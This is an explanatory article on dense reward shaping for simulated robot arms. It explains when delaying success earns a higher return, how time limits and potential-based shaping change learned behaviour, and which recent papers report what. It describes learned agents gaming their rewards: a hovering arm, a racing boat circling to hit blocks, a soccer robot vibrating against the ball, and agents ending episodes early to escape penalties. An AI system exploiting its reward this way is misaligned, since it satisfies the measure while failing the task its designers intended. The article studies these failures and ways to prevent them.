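# Why robots trained on dense rewards finish slowly, how training loses fast solutions, and what self-imitation changes

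## How a robot learns from dense rewards

Reinforcement learning methods train a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase their total. Roboticists use these methods to train controllers for robot arms and legs, often in simulators that run thousands of copies of a robot at once. Designers specify what the robot should do mainly through the rewards. For tasks with many stages, they usually reward partial progress as well as completion.

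A robot arm has to pick up a peg and push it into a hole, with 150 time steps for each attempt. In a quick success, the hand goes straight to the peg, grips it, carries it across and has it in the hole at step 50. In a slow success, the hand fumbles the grip, bumps the peg against the rim several times and gets it in at step 130. In a failed attempt, the hand carries the peg to within a centimetre of the hole and holds it there until time runs out. Anyone watching would rank the quick success first and the failure last, but whether the rewards produce the same ranking in training depends on how they add up.

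### States, episodes and returns

Peg insertion is a task in Meta-World, a collection of 50 simulated tabletop tasks for a single robot arm, such as closing a drawer or assembling parts. Each task has a dense reward, meaning a reward at every step or nearly every step, which people wrote by hand to guide the arm. In *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning*, Jia and Chen (2026) trained simulated arms on 15 of these tasks at Duke University. Most of the numbers that follow come from their settings.

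The state is the situation at one time step. In Meta-World, the arm's controller receives it as 39 numbers. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) lists these as the position of the hand, the opening of the gripper, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same quantities one step earlier, and the location of the goal. An action is four numbers, three for how far to move the hand and one for the gripper. The policy is a probabilistic rule for choosing an action in each state. Jia and Chen use a neural network that outputs a preferred action, and random variation around that action lets the arm try new movements.

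An episode is one attempt, starting when the scene is reset. The horizon is the maximum number of steps in an episode. Jia and Chen's horizon is 150 steps, or two and a half seconds of simulated time at 60 commands a second.

The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, with later ones weighted down. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

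G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first step and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, usually a number just below 1. Jia and Chen set γ to 0.995 and the basic success reward, which the arm earns once, on completing the task, to 100. A success at step 50 then adds about 78 to the return as measured from the start of the episode, and a success at step 130 adds about 52. The hovering attempt adds nothing. On the success reward alone, then, the three attempts come out in the right order. Dense rewards can upset that order, because the slow success and the hovering attempt collect them for longer.

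How an episode ends also affects the sum. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a widely used software interface for such experiments, distinguishes termination, which depends on the state reached, from truncation, which depends only on the clock. In Jia and Chen's set-up, the episode terminates when the peg goes into the hole. No reward can follow, so the learning program counts later reward as zero. The hovering attempt is truncated while the arm could still have carried on, so the program adds an estimate of the reward the arm would have collected.

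Pardo and colleagues show that this estimate can decide what a robot learns. If the task has a real deadline, they argue, the program should receive the remaining time as an input and count no rewards after the deadline. If the time limit only keeps training varied, the program should add the estimate. With it, their simulated one-legged hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps and learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. Jia and Chen also treat their tasks as open-ended, reasoning that nobody knows beforehand how many steps a robot will need. As a result, an arm still hovering at step 150 gets credit for the rewards it could be expected to earn after the cut-off.

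### Why designers pay for progress

An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random. To earn the success reward, the arm has to reach the peg, grip it, carry it to the hole and push it in, all within one episode. Suppose, for illustration, that it completes each of these four stages one time in twenty. It would then complete the task once in 160,000 episodes. Jia and Chen allow 50 million steps for a Meta-World task, or about 333,000 full-length episodes, so an arm that never improved would succeed about twice. All the other episodes would have a return of zero, and nothing in the data would show that a near miss was better than a wild swing.

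Reward shaping adds rewards for intermediate progress, so the program has something to compare from the start. According to McLean and colleagues, Meta-World's designers wrote a reward for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, then adapted it to the other tasks. Parts of this reward guide the arm to reach for the object, grasp it and move it to its goal. A later set of rewards runs from 0 to 10 per step and reaches 10 when the arm has solved the task. With a reward of this kind, an episode in which the hand drifts towards the peg already earns a little more than one in which it drifts away.

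The size of the rewards matters as well as their direction. Meta-World's original reward for success in the pick-and-place task was around 1,200 per step. When McLean and colleagues trained several algorithms on many tasks at once, every algorithm did better with the 0-to-10 rewards, whose totals vary less between tasks. These figures do not apply directly to Jia and Chen's experiments, which used MTBench, a version of Meta-World for fast parallel simulation. For MTBench, Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) swapped in a different arm and retuned each reward until the arm could learn the task, as they describe in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*.

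Good dense rewards are harder to obtain outside simulation. According to *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025), Meta-World's hand-designed rewards make learning efficient but are unrealistic for real robots, because such rewards are hard to write without access to the true state of the world. In *Learning Dense Reward with Temporal Variant Self-Supervision*, Wu, Luo and Li (2022) tried to avoid this problem by having a network learn a dense reward from sensor data. Their learned rewards led to faster convergence than the alternatives they tested on door opening and on joint assembly, which is similar to the peg task, though they call these results preliminary.

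### From rewards to a changed policy

Jia and Chen train their arms with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method from OpenAI that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced and that has become one of the most popular in the field. It involves two learned functions, the policy and a critic. The critic is an estimate of the return to be expected from a given state onwards:

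V(s) ≈ average return from state s under the current policy

Training adjusts the critic to shrink the squared gap between its estimates and the returns computed from the arm's experience. With the critic in hand, the program can ask of each action how much better it turned out than expected. This is the advantage, and in its simplest form it covers one step:

A = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the state it led to. If the critic estimates the return from the current state at 60, and an action earns 2 and leads to a state with an estimated return of 63, the advantage is 2 + 0.995 × 63 − 60, or about 4.7. PPO normally combines such differences over several consecutive steps. The formula has no term for finishing the task, so an action that keeps the peg beside the hole has a positive advantage whenever its reward plus the discounted value of the next state exceeds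 the critic's estimate for the current state.

The policy update then makes actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely, within limits. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the changed policy divided by its probability under the policy that gathered the data. PPO adjusts the policy to increase the average, over all the steps in the batch, of

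min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds and ε is typically 0.2. For an action with a positive advantage, the score stops rising once the action has become 1.2 times as likely as before, so there is no further gain in pushing it up. For an action with a negative advantage, the gain stops at 0.8 times. The limit is soft, since it removes the incentive for a larger change without forbidding one, but it makes a great difference. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. With ε at 0.2 the average was 0.82, and with no limit at all it was −0.39, dragged below zero by a disastrous result on one of the seven.

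In each round of PPO, the program uses the current policy to gather a batch of experience, computes the advantages, and passes over the batch several times while adjusting both functions. It then discards the batch and gathers a new one with the changed policy. In Jia and Chen's Meta-World runs, 6,400 simulated arms take 32 steps each, or 204,800 steps per batch. The program passes over each batch five times, and the whole budget allows about 244 rounds.

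PPO discards each batch after using it because the method is on-policy. Its advantages describe how actions turned out for the policy that took them, and they become less reliable as the policy changes. But discarding batches makes it harder to learn from a rare success. The quick insertion takes 50 steps and a batch holds only 32 from each arm, so by the time the peg goes in, PPO has already used and discarded the opening moves. It can credit those moves for the success only through the critic, in later rounds, and only if the arm passes through similar states again. Once PPO discards the episode's last batch, all that remains of the episode is the change it made to the two networks.

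Other methods store old experience in a replay buffer and sample from it repeatedly. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a well-known example, learns a value for each pair of state and action. It can keep learning from a stored step long after the policy that produced it has changed, because the recorded reward and next state are still accurate for that action. In the version that Joshi and colleagues tested, the buffer holds five million steps.

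With thousands of simulators, SAC, which uses replay, did worse than PPO, which trains only on recent experience. Joshi and colleagues trained both methods on ten Meta-World tasks at once. PPO took about 22 minutes to get through 200 million steps of experience and SAC took about 12 hours, and PPO's success rate was substantially higher. Even a replay buffer of five million steps would hold only about eight full-length episodes from each of the 4,096 simulators in that experiment. If new steps replace the oldest, an early lucky success would not stay in the buffer for long.

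### Distraction and forgetting

Jia and Chen describe two ways this kind of training can go wrong. One, which they call distraction, arises with dense rewards. A robot can achieve a high return while exploiting high-reward intermediate states, getting stuck near a partly solved configuration, or taking a much longer path than it needs to complete the task. The hovering attempt and the slow insertion are examples.

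Jia and Chen call the other fault forgetting. Successful episodes may be rare, and later updates can move the policy away from the behaviour that produced them, so the agent has to rediscover that behaviour, perhaps several times. In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, they presented both faults as problems in robot manipulation with reward shaping. The revised paper ties distraction to dense rewards and illustrates forgetting with sparse ones, which the agent receives only when it completes the task. It also adds experiments on 15 tasks from MiniGrid.

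MiniGrid is a set of small two-dimensional grid worlds. *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (2021) lists seven actions for the agent, which cover moving and handling objects such as keys and doors. The rewards are sparse and, by default, slightly higher when the agent finishes faster. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the default formula as 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). Jia and Chen instead set the basic success reward at 100, as on Meta-World.

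Distraction and forgetting are separate faults, and each needs its own evidence. Distraction comes from the rewards. If hovering or dawdling has a higher return than finishing quickly, even a flawless learning method will settle on it. Forgetting comes from the training updates and can happen even when only success is rewarded. The two can be hard to tell apart. In Jia and Chen's own example of distraction, the policy drifts away from a success it had already found, which could also describe forgetting. Either fault could explain why an arm that once inserted the peg at step 50 now takes 130 steps. Jia and Chen propose one remedy for both, Temporal Self-Imitation Learning (TSIL), which rewards and replays the agent's own fastest successes.

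## When finishing late earns more than finishing early

An arm that hovers beside the hole keeps earning dense rewards. Whether hovering earns more than pushing the peg in depends on the reward per step, the success reward and the discount factor. It also depends on what reward the learning program counts after the arm succeeds and after time runs out.

### The delay condition

Suppose the arm holds the peg at the mouth of the hole and could push it in at any step. Each step of waiting earns a dense reward of c. Pushing the peg in earns the success reward R and ends the episode, so no reward follows. An arm that finishes at once has a return of R from that point on. An arm that waits n steps and then finishes has a return of

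c + γ·c + … + γⁿ⁻¹·c + γⁿ·R = c·(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ·R

since the success reward now comes n steps later and loses weight with each of them. Subtracting R gives the change in return from waiting:

(1 − γⁿ) · ( c/(1 − γ) − R )

The factor 1 − γⁿ is positive however long the wait, so delay pays exactly when

c > (1 − γ)·R

With Jia and Chen's discount factor of 0.995 and success reward of 100, the threshold is 0.5 per step. Delaying success by one step reduces its value from 100 to 99.5, so a dense reward above 0.5 for that step more than makes up for the loss.

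The condition does not depend on the length of the wait. If waiting one step raises the return, waiting a hundred raises it more. At c = 1, the gain is 0.5 for one step and 39.4 for a hundred. The term c/(1 − γ), here 200 times c, is the return from waiting forever, so the condition compares never finishing with finishing now.

PPO's advantage formula gives the same result. Suppose a policy already pushes the peg in at once, and its critic correctly estimates the return at the mouth of the hole as 100. At c = 1, if random variation makes the arm wait for one step, the advantage of waiting is 1 + 0.995 × 100 − 100 = 0.5. Because this is positive, PPO makes waiting more likely, so correct updates move the policy away from the fast solution it already had.

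The threshold is lower if the arm often fails when it tries to finish. Suppose a push succeeds with probability p and otherwise knocks the peg out of reach, after which the arm earns nothing. A push then earns p·R on average, and delaying earns more when c exceeds (1 − γ)·p·R. If only one push in five succeeds, a dense reward of just over 0.1 per step makes hovering the better choice. This lower threshold applies early in training, when the arm still fails at most insertions.

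A smaller discount factor raises the threshold, to 1 per step at 0.99 and to 10 at 0.9. But at 0.9, a success 130 steps away adds only about 0.0001 to the return at the start of the episode, far too little to guide an untrained arm. Jia and Chen make this objection when they call the discount factor a blunt way to express a preference for speed. With no discounting, the threshold is zero, so a later finish earns a higher return whenever the reward for waiting is positive.

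Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated hopper that earns a bonus at every step for staying upright. With PPO, a discount factor of 1 and no information about the time remaining, it learned to stay in place and collect the bonus. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat in a racing game that kept circling and hitting the same green blocks instead of finishing. DeepMind (2020) explains that the reward for each hit had changed the optimal policy.

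### Three attempts at the peg

The same arithmetic gives a score for a whole episode. In this example, the arm earns a dense reward of c at every step from the start. The episode lasts at most 150 steps, and for now nothing after that counts. A quick success takes 30 steps, a slow one takes 130, and a hovering arm runs out of time at step 150. The success reward comes after the last dense reward, so its weight is γ³⁰ for the quick success and γ¹³⁰ for the slow one.

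| Episode | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at step 30 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 114.0 | 119.5 |
| Success at step 130 | 52.1 | 100.0 | 147.9 | 167.0 |
| Hovering to step 150 | 0 | 52.9 | 105.7 | 126.8 |

At the threshold of c = 0.5, both successes have a return of 100, so the arm gains nothing by finishing sooner. At c = 1, the slow success has a return about 34 points higher than the quick one, and hovering still has the lowest return. Hovering overtakes the quick success once c passes about 1.11, so at c = 1.2 the arm earns more by hovering and failing the task than by finishing it quickly.

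Between 0.5 and 1.11, either success earns more than hovering until the time limit, but the slow success earns more than the quick one. Completion time would reveal this problem, but the success rate would not, since an arm that always inserts the peg at step 130 succeeds every time.

These figures are illustrative, and nobody measured the values of c. A real dense reward also varies, usually starting low and rising as the peg nears the hole, so it matters where the arm spends its extra steps. Extra steps before the arm reaches the peg may earn less than half a point each, in which case the delay lowers the return, while extra steps at the mouth of the hole earn the highest dense rewards short of success. If the rewards make a robot slow, it should linger in states that look nearly finished, which fits Jia and Chen's description of robots stuck near partly solved configurations.

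### When time runs out

The 105.7 points for hovering exclude any reward after step 150, but Jia and Chen's program adds an estimate of later reward when it truncates an episode. If the arm would keep hovering at c = 1, the correct estimate at the cut-off is 200. Discounted to the start of the episode, that estimate adds 94.3 points, which raises the return from hovering to 200.

Hovering now has a higher return than both the quick success (114.0) and the slow success (147.9). This is true whenever c is above 0.5, so a slow success no longer has the highest return of the three for any dense reward. The best policy finishes as soon as it can when c is below 0.5 and never finishes when c is above 0.5. If an arm trained this way regularly finishes at step 130, something outside this simple model must be involved. For instance, random variation in its actions may eventually knock the peg into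 the hole, or its dense reward may fall when it stays in one place.

A real deadline changes the best plan. If no reward counts after step 150 and the policy receives the remaining time as an input, it earns the most at c = 1 by hovering for as long as possible and pushing the peg in at the very end, for a return of 152.9. The Last Moment problem, a tiny task built by Pardo and colleagues, has the same structure. The agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step. The best policy waits until the final step and then jumps. An agent that receives the remaining time can learn this, but an agent without it does best by never jumping.

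Pardo and colleagues' hopper behaved similarly when its input included the remaining time. It learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit to gain distance, which they call a "photo finish". With a longer limit, the hopper would have fallen and ended the episode. A policy trained with a time limit can therefore perform poorly on a task without one.

Pardo and colleagues also describe a common mistake, in which the program treats running out of time as a true ending but the policy and critic receive no information about the clock. The same hovering position is then sometimes followed by more reward and sometimes by nothing, and the critic settles on an average. To such a program, an arm that hovers for all 150 steps appears to face a 1-in-150 chance of the episode ending at each step. A critic that learns from one step at a time would then value hovering at c = 1 at

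1 / (1 − 0.995 × 149/150) ≈ 86

which is less than the 100 points for finishing at once. The mistake removes the incentive to hover until c reaches about 1.16. PPO combines several steps in its estimates, so its figure would differ, but two laboratories with the same rewards could still see opposite behaviour because their programs handle time limits differently.

The mistake is not a good remedy for hovering, because it distorts other choices. Pardo and colleagues showed this in a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points. Each move subtracted 1 point, staying put subtracted nothing, and episodes lasted three steps. An agent that received the remaining time went to the nearer goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed put. An agent whose program added the estimate at the cut-off always headed for the goal worth 50, which is the right choice without a deadline. The agent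 trained with the mistake always headed for the nearer goal, even when it had too few steps left to reach it.

### When the episode continues after success

The delay condition assumes that success ends the episode. Suppose instead that the episode continues and the arm earns g at every step with the peg in the hole, with no single success reward. In an open-ended task, waiting n steps before inserting the peg changes the return by

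(1 − γⁿ) · (c − g)/(1 − γ)

This is negative whenever the finished state gives more reward per step than waiting, so finishing earlier gives a higher return at any discount factor below 1. With c = 1, g = 2 and only the 150 steps counted, the quick success has a return of 183.5, the slow success 115.6 and hovering 105.7. The dense reward for waiting is the same as in the earlier example, but the returns are now in the right order.

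Ending an episode sets all later rewards to zero, so if every reward in the task is positive, the robot always earns more by carrying on. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced failures in imitation learning to this effect. In the methods they studied, a network called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's demonstrated actions from the robot's. The reward for acting like the expert is calculated from the network's output D, a number between 0 and 1. Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

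Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the positive formula with three states: a start, a halfway point and a goal. The expert moves from the start to the halfway point and then to the goal. A wasteful agent goes back from the halfway point to the start once, then repeats the expert's route. Even if the backward move earns nothing, the agent collects the reward for the first move twice. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route has the higher return only if the first move earns less than about 2% of what the final move earns. They calculate that a fully trained discriminator would give a reward of about 0.3 for the first move and 0.477 for the last. With those rewards, the expert's route has a return of about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06.

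The same problem appeared with a simulated Kuka robot arm and three blocks on a table. In one task the arm had to reach a given block in as few frames as possible, and in the other it had to push one block up against another. People recorded 600 demonstrations by controlling the arm through a virtual-reality headset. With the positive formula and no special treatment of episode endings, the arm completely failed to learn the demonstrated behaviour.

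On other tasks the same bias helps. A simulated hopper's episode ends when it falls, so a positive reward at every step encourages it to stay up. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every input, which made the reward constant and removed all information about the expert. The hopper still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than one trained to copy the demonstrations directly. A good score on such a task may therefore be weak evidence that the program has learned a useful reward.

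When c is negative, waiting always lowers the return in the peg example, which is why designers add step penalties to encourage speed. But if failure ends the episode, a robot can also avoid further penalties by failing. Kostrikov and colleagues describe this problem in a reward formula that can give positive or negative values. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the robot from the expert, so most rewards are negative. Robots then commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

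Their remedy is to learn a reward for the state after the episode has ended, instead of leaving it at zero. If that state gives a reward of a at every step forever, the per-step reward needed to make delay worthwhile in the peg example rises from (1 − γ)·R to (1 − γ)·R + γ·a. Hovering at c = 1 would no longer increase the return once a exceeded about 0.5. With this change, the Kuka arm quickly learned from the same kind of human demonstrations. The method infers the extra reward from an expert's behaviour, so designers who write their rewards by hand would have to choose it themselves. They could also use potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in progress rather than nearness to the goal.

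### How large the rewards are in Meta-World

Jia and Chen do not report the size of the dense rewards in their experiments, so c is unknown for their tasks. The nearest guide is the standard version of Meta-World, whose newer rewards range from 0 to 10 per step. If hovering earned 1 point per step, that would be twice the threshold. If it earned 5, the success reward would have to be at least 1,000 to remove the incentive to delay.

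These rewards suit episodes that continue after success. In the fixed-length episodes that McLean and colleagues describe, an arm that solves the task early can earn 10 points at each remaining step, more than in any unfinished state. Ending the episode at success removes those rewards. For an arm that finishes at step 30 of 150, another 120 steps at 10 points each would be worth about 904 points at that moment, with a discount factor of 0.995. A single success reward of 100 replaces only about a ninth of that. The same dense rewards can therefore encourage the arm to finish quickly when the episode continues after success, but to delay when success ends it.

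Jia and Chen end the episode at success, but they use MTBench's retuned rewards. The MTBench paper reports total rewards, not per-step rewards. When Joshi and colleagues trained a plain version of PPO on ten tasks at once, the total averaged about 1,033 per episode, or about 6.9 per step if episodes ran for the full 150 steps. This average covers every stage of every task, possibly including time after success, so it doesn't measure the reward for hovering. But it suggests that typical MTBench rewards were several points per step.

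It is unclear from the paper whether MTBench ends an episode at success. Joshi and colleagues count a success if the object comes close enough to the goal at any point in the episode, which is possible under either rule. The high total is weak evidence that episodes continue. If the retuned rewards still have a maximum of 10 per step, an arm needs at least 104 steps to collect 1,033 points, so either episodes continue after success or the arms take most of the available time to succeed. But the retuning may have changed the maximum.

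The MTBench results also show that a higher return doesn't always mean more successes. Joshi and colleagues tested GRPO, which resembles PPO but has no critic and learns from the returns of whole episodes. On the ten tasks, GRPO had a higher success rate than plain PPO (95% intervals of 88.3% to 94.0% and 87.0% to 88.0%) but a lower average total reward (about 916 against 1,033). The GRPO arms may have reached the goal later, or left it again after succeeding, but we can't tell which from the averages.

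Jia and Chen's program also rescales rewards during training, dividing each one by a running measure of how much the rewards vary. This scales c and R by the same factor, so it does not affect whether delay increases the return. The program does not subtract the average reward. Doing so would matter, because rewards below the average would become negative and act as step penalties. If hovering in their experiments earned close to MTBench's average of 6.9 points per step, that was nearly 14 times the threshold, and the policy with the highest return would have left the peg outside the hole.

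## Shaping rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so the bicycle circled near the start, collecting reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell discussed this case in a 1999 paper, *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, along with a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

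Both robots had found a loop, a sequence of states that ends where it began and earns a positive total reward. A robot can repeat such a loop until the episode ends. If an arm with a peg earned a reward for approaching the hole and lost nothing for retreating, it could back away and approach again repeatedly. Hovering is the shortest loop, since the arm is back in the same state after one step.

### The policy-invariance theorem

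Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy starts from a potential, a number Φ(s) (phi) that the designer assigns to each state, usually higher for states nearer the goal. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The designer adds F to the task's own reward, such as the 100 points for inserting the peg. According to the theorem, any policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) relies on this guarantee to stop a robot from hovering near its target instead of completing a placement. The potential can be any bounded function of the state, so even a badly chosen one leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

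The proof rests on a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over n steps from a starting state s₀, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

(γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ·(γ·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γⁿ·Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in between cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same weight. If the task goes on forever, γⁿ shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). The arm cannot change the state it started in, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. A quick success, a slow success and a hovering attempt therefore stay in the same order as under the success reward alone.

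With a discount factor γ of 1, the shaping rewards around a loop add up to zero, so the bicycle would have lost on the second half of each lap what it gained on the first. With γ below 1, a loop of n steps that starts and ends in state s reduces the discounted return by (1 − γⁿ)·Φ(s), and waiting in s for one step reduces it by (1 − γ)·Φ(s).

This penalty for waiting adds no preference for speed. Suppose the potential is 60 at the mouth of the hole and zero once the peg is in. Pushing the peg in at once earns the success reward of 100 and loses the potential of 60, for a return of 40. Waiting one step first incurs a penalty of 0.005 × 60 = 0.3 and discounts the 40 to 39.8, for a return of 39.5. The delay lowers the return by 0.5, exactly as it would with the success reward alone, because the 0.3 penalty cancels what the arm gains by losing its potential of 60 a step later.

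Designers often use the negative of the distance to the goal as the potential. Waiting then earns a small positive reward, because −(1 − γ)·Φ(s) is positive when Φ(s) is negative, but the same cancellation removes the gain. An ordinary dense reward of more than 0.5 per step made waiting worthwhile under the delay condition, but no potential can do that as long as the program handles the end of the episode correctly.

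### Potentials at the end of an episode

The leftover term γⁿ·Φ(sₙ) vanishes only if the task never ends. In an episode of n steps, it stays in the return and differs between policies. Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that this term can change which policy is best, and that setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends removes the problem.

Suppose pressing the peg hard against the rim triggers a safety stop, which ends the episode. Let the potential be zero at the start, 450 at the rim and 500 with the peg in the hole. With a discount factor γ of 0.995, an arm that triggers the stop at step 30 keeps a leftover of 450 × γ³⁰, or about 387. An arm that inserts the peg at step 130 receives 100 for success and keeps a leftover of 500, which together are worth 600 × γ¹³⁰, or about 313, at the start of the episode. Triggering the stop therefore gives the higher return. If the potential is set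 to zero in both final states, the stop returns 0 and insertion returns about 52, so inserting the peg is better.

If the program adds an estimate of later reward when a time limit cuts off an attempt, as Jia and Chen's does, it should not set the potential to zero at the cut-off. A correct estimate already includes −Φ(sₙ), the total of all the shaping rewards still to come, which cancels the leftover. Setting the potential to zero as well would subtract the same amount twice. An arm hovering at a potential of 60 after 150 steps would then wrongly lose about 28 points from its return. If the time limit is a real deadline, the potential at the cut-off should be zero.

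### What goes wrong without the discount factor

A simpler way to reward progress is to use the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, show that this changes the task whenever the learning program discounts later rewards. The discounted sum of the differences is

(1 − γ)·( Φ(s₁) + γ·Φ(s₂) + γ²·Φ(s₃) + … ) − Φ(s₀)

so the robot earns the most by spending its time in states with high potential. Tan and colleagues call this the "semantic trap". They argue that a robot will reach a state of high progress and stay there instead of taking the risk of completing the task.

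This argument depends on the risk. With plain differences, waiting earns exactly zero per step, which is below the delay threshold, and the finished state normally has the highest potential. So an arm that can always insert the peg from its current position still does best by inserting it at once.

The result changes if the arm often fails. Suppose progress runs from 0 to 1, the success reward is 1, and the arm is holding the peg at a progress of 0.9. A successful push earns 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. A failed push knocks the peg out of reach, which returns progress to zero and loses 0.9. Hovering earns nothing, so a push is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 45% of the time. With the discount factor restored, hovering forever loses 0.9 in total, the same as a failed push, so the arm should push if it has any chance of success.

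Dropping the discount factor from the shaping term can also favour a slow success over a quicker one. Suppose one arm turns the peg round before carrying it, so its measured progress stays at zero until it completes the task at step 100. Another carries the peg straight to the hole, reaches a progress of 0.9 at step 10, then fumbles until it succeeds at step 130. With only a success reward of 1, their returns are about 0.61 and 0.52. Adding the plain differences in progress raises these to about 1.2 and 1.4, so the slower arm has the higher return.

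### Robo-Dopamine's corrected reward

Tan and colleagues estimate progress with a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input. They trained it on about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people. It compares images from before and after a movement, usually from several cameras, and estimates the change in progress. For a forward movement it gives the share of the remaining distance that the robot covered. For a backward movement it gives the share of earlier progress that the robot lost. The program averages three estimates, one accumulated step by step, one measured from the start and one from the goal, into a progress score between 0 and 1. It then uses this score as the potential:

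r = r_gold + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r_gold is 1 on completing the task and 0 otherwise.

On ten simulated tasks, robots trained with this reward reached an average success rate of 81.0%, compared with 79.9% for a success reward alone. They reached 80% of their final success rate in 395 attempts instead of 560. The robots learned faster but ended up at about the same level, as one would hope from shaping that leaves the task unchanged.

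The gap was larger on eight real-robot tasks, with 95.2% success against 68.0%, and 150 attempts against 183. But Tan and colleagues used a different learning algorithm for each side of this comparison, so shaping may not account for the whole gap. Robots that only copied 50 human demonstrations succeeded 9.8% of the time.

A test on three of the real tasks bears more directly on the theorem. Removing the policy-invariant shaping lowered the success rate more than any other change, from 85.0% with the full method to 41.3%. The rate was higher with only one of the three progress estimates (62.5% to 70.0%) and without the demonstration that adapts the model to a new task (63.2%). Tan and colleagues report that without invariant shaping, the robot reached "good-enough" states and stalled there. This fits the calculation for risky pushes, though success rates alone cannot show that stalling had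 the highest return.

The corrected reward still depends on recognising success. To let robots train without a person watching, Tan and colleagues count the task as complete when the estimated progress reaches 0.95. If the model gives that score to a peg resting at the mouth of the hole, the arm earns the success reward without inserting the peg. The theorem would then preserve the best policy for the wrong reward. In a separate test, which used a different rule from the 0.95 threshold, the model sorted 180 real-robot attempts into successes, partial successes and failures with 92.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 83.9% with a single camera, whose view of an object the hand can block.

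The step-by-step estimate depends on how the robot reached its current state, so two arms in the same position can have different progress scores. The shaping rewards still cancel along each path, but a critic that receives only the current state cannot predict them exactly.

### Progress rewards that do not fit the theorem

Several other recent methods learn a measure of progress from video and combine it with a reward for success. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) rewards the predicted change in progress, while *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rewards the level of progress. The table shows the progress reward each method adds and the reward an arm receives for waiting at progress Φ. In it, C is the number of steps in a block of actions, T is the maximum length of an episode, and Ψ is an extra potential for milestones.

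| Method | Reward for progress | Reward for waiting | Fits the theorem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | −(1 − γ)·Φ | Yes, with correct endings |
| Xu and colleagues | The same, plus the discounted change in Ψ | −(1 − γ)·(Φ + Ψ) | Yes, with correct endings |
| Liu and colleagues | Predicted change between two frames | About 0 | No |
| Fang and colleagues, in simulation | (C/T)·Φ per block | (C/T)·Φ per block | No |
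| Fang and colleagues, on a real robot | Φ, with a penalty of 1 | Φ − 1 | No |

Liu and colleagues trained a model on 100 expert videos for each of ten Meta-World tasks. The model takes two frames and predicts how far apart they are, as a fraction of the whole video, with a negative sign if they are in reverse order. During training, the robot's reward is the predicted distance between each frame and the next, plus a weighted reward for success. The paper cites the potential-based form, which includes a discount factor, but the reward it uses leaves that factor out.

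The second departure from the theorem is that the model predicts each distance separately, so the predictions around a loop need not add up to zero. Training on reversed frames pushes their sum toward zero but does not guarantee that it reaches zero. If the model gave a motionless arm a small positive reward, the delay condition would apply.

A large success reward limits the incentive to delay finishing. Liu and colleagues set its weight at ten times the largest progress reward seen in roughly the first 100 episodes. If success ends the episode and the discount factor is 0.995, delay is worthwhile only when the robot can earn more than 5% of that largest progress reward per step by standing still. Their results also held with several fixed weights on three tasks.

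After 200,000 training steps per task, Liu and colleagues' robots succeeded almost every time on nine of the ten tasks. They also did better than robots trained with Meta-World's hand-written dense rewards on nine tasks. Without the success reward, the robots completed parts of the tasks but never finished one within the same number of training steps. A reward can therefore fail the theorem's conditions and still train a robot well, at least as measured by success rate. The results don't include completion times, so a preference for slow successes could have gone unnoticed.

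Fang and colleagues depart further from the theorem. They trained a model to score progress at each moment from 0 to 1, using about 27,000 episodes, many of them deliberate failures such as missed grasps and dropped objects. In simulation, the robot acts in blocks of five steps. After each block, it earns its progress score multiplied by 5 and divided by the maximum episode length, and it earns 1 for success.

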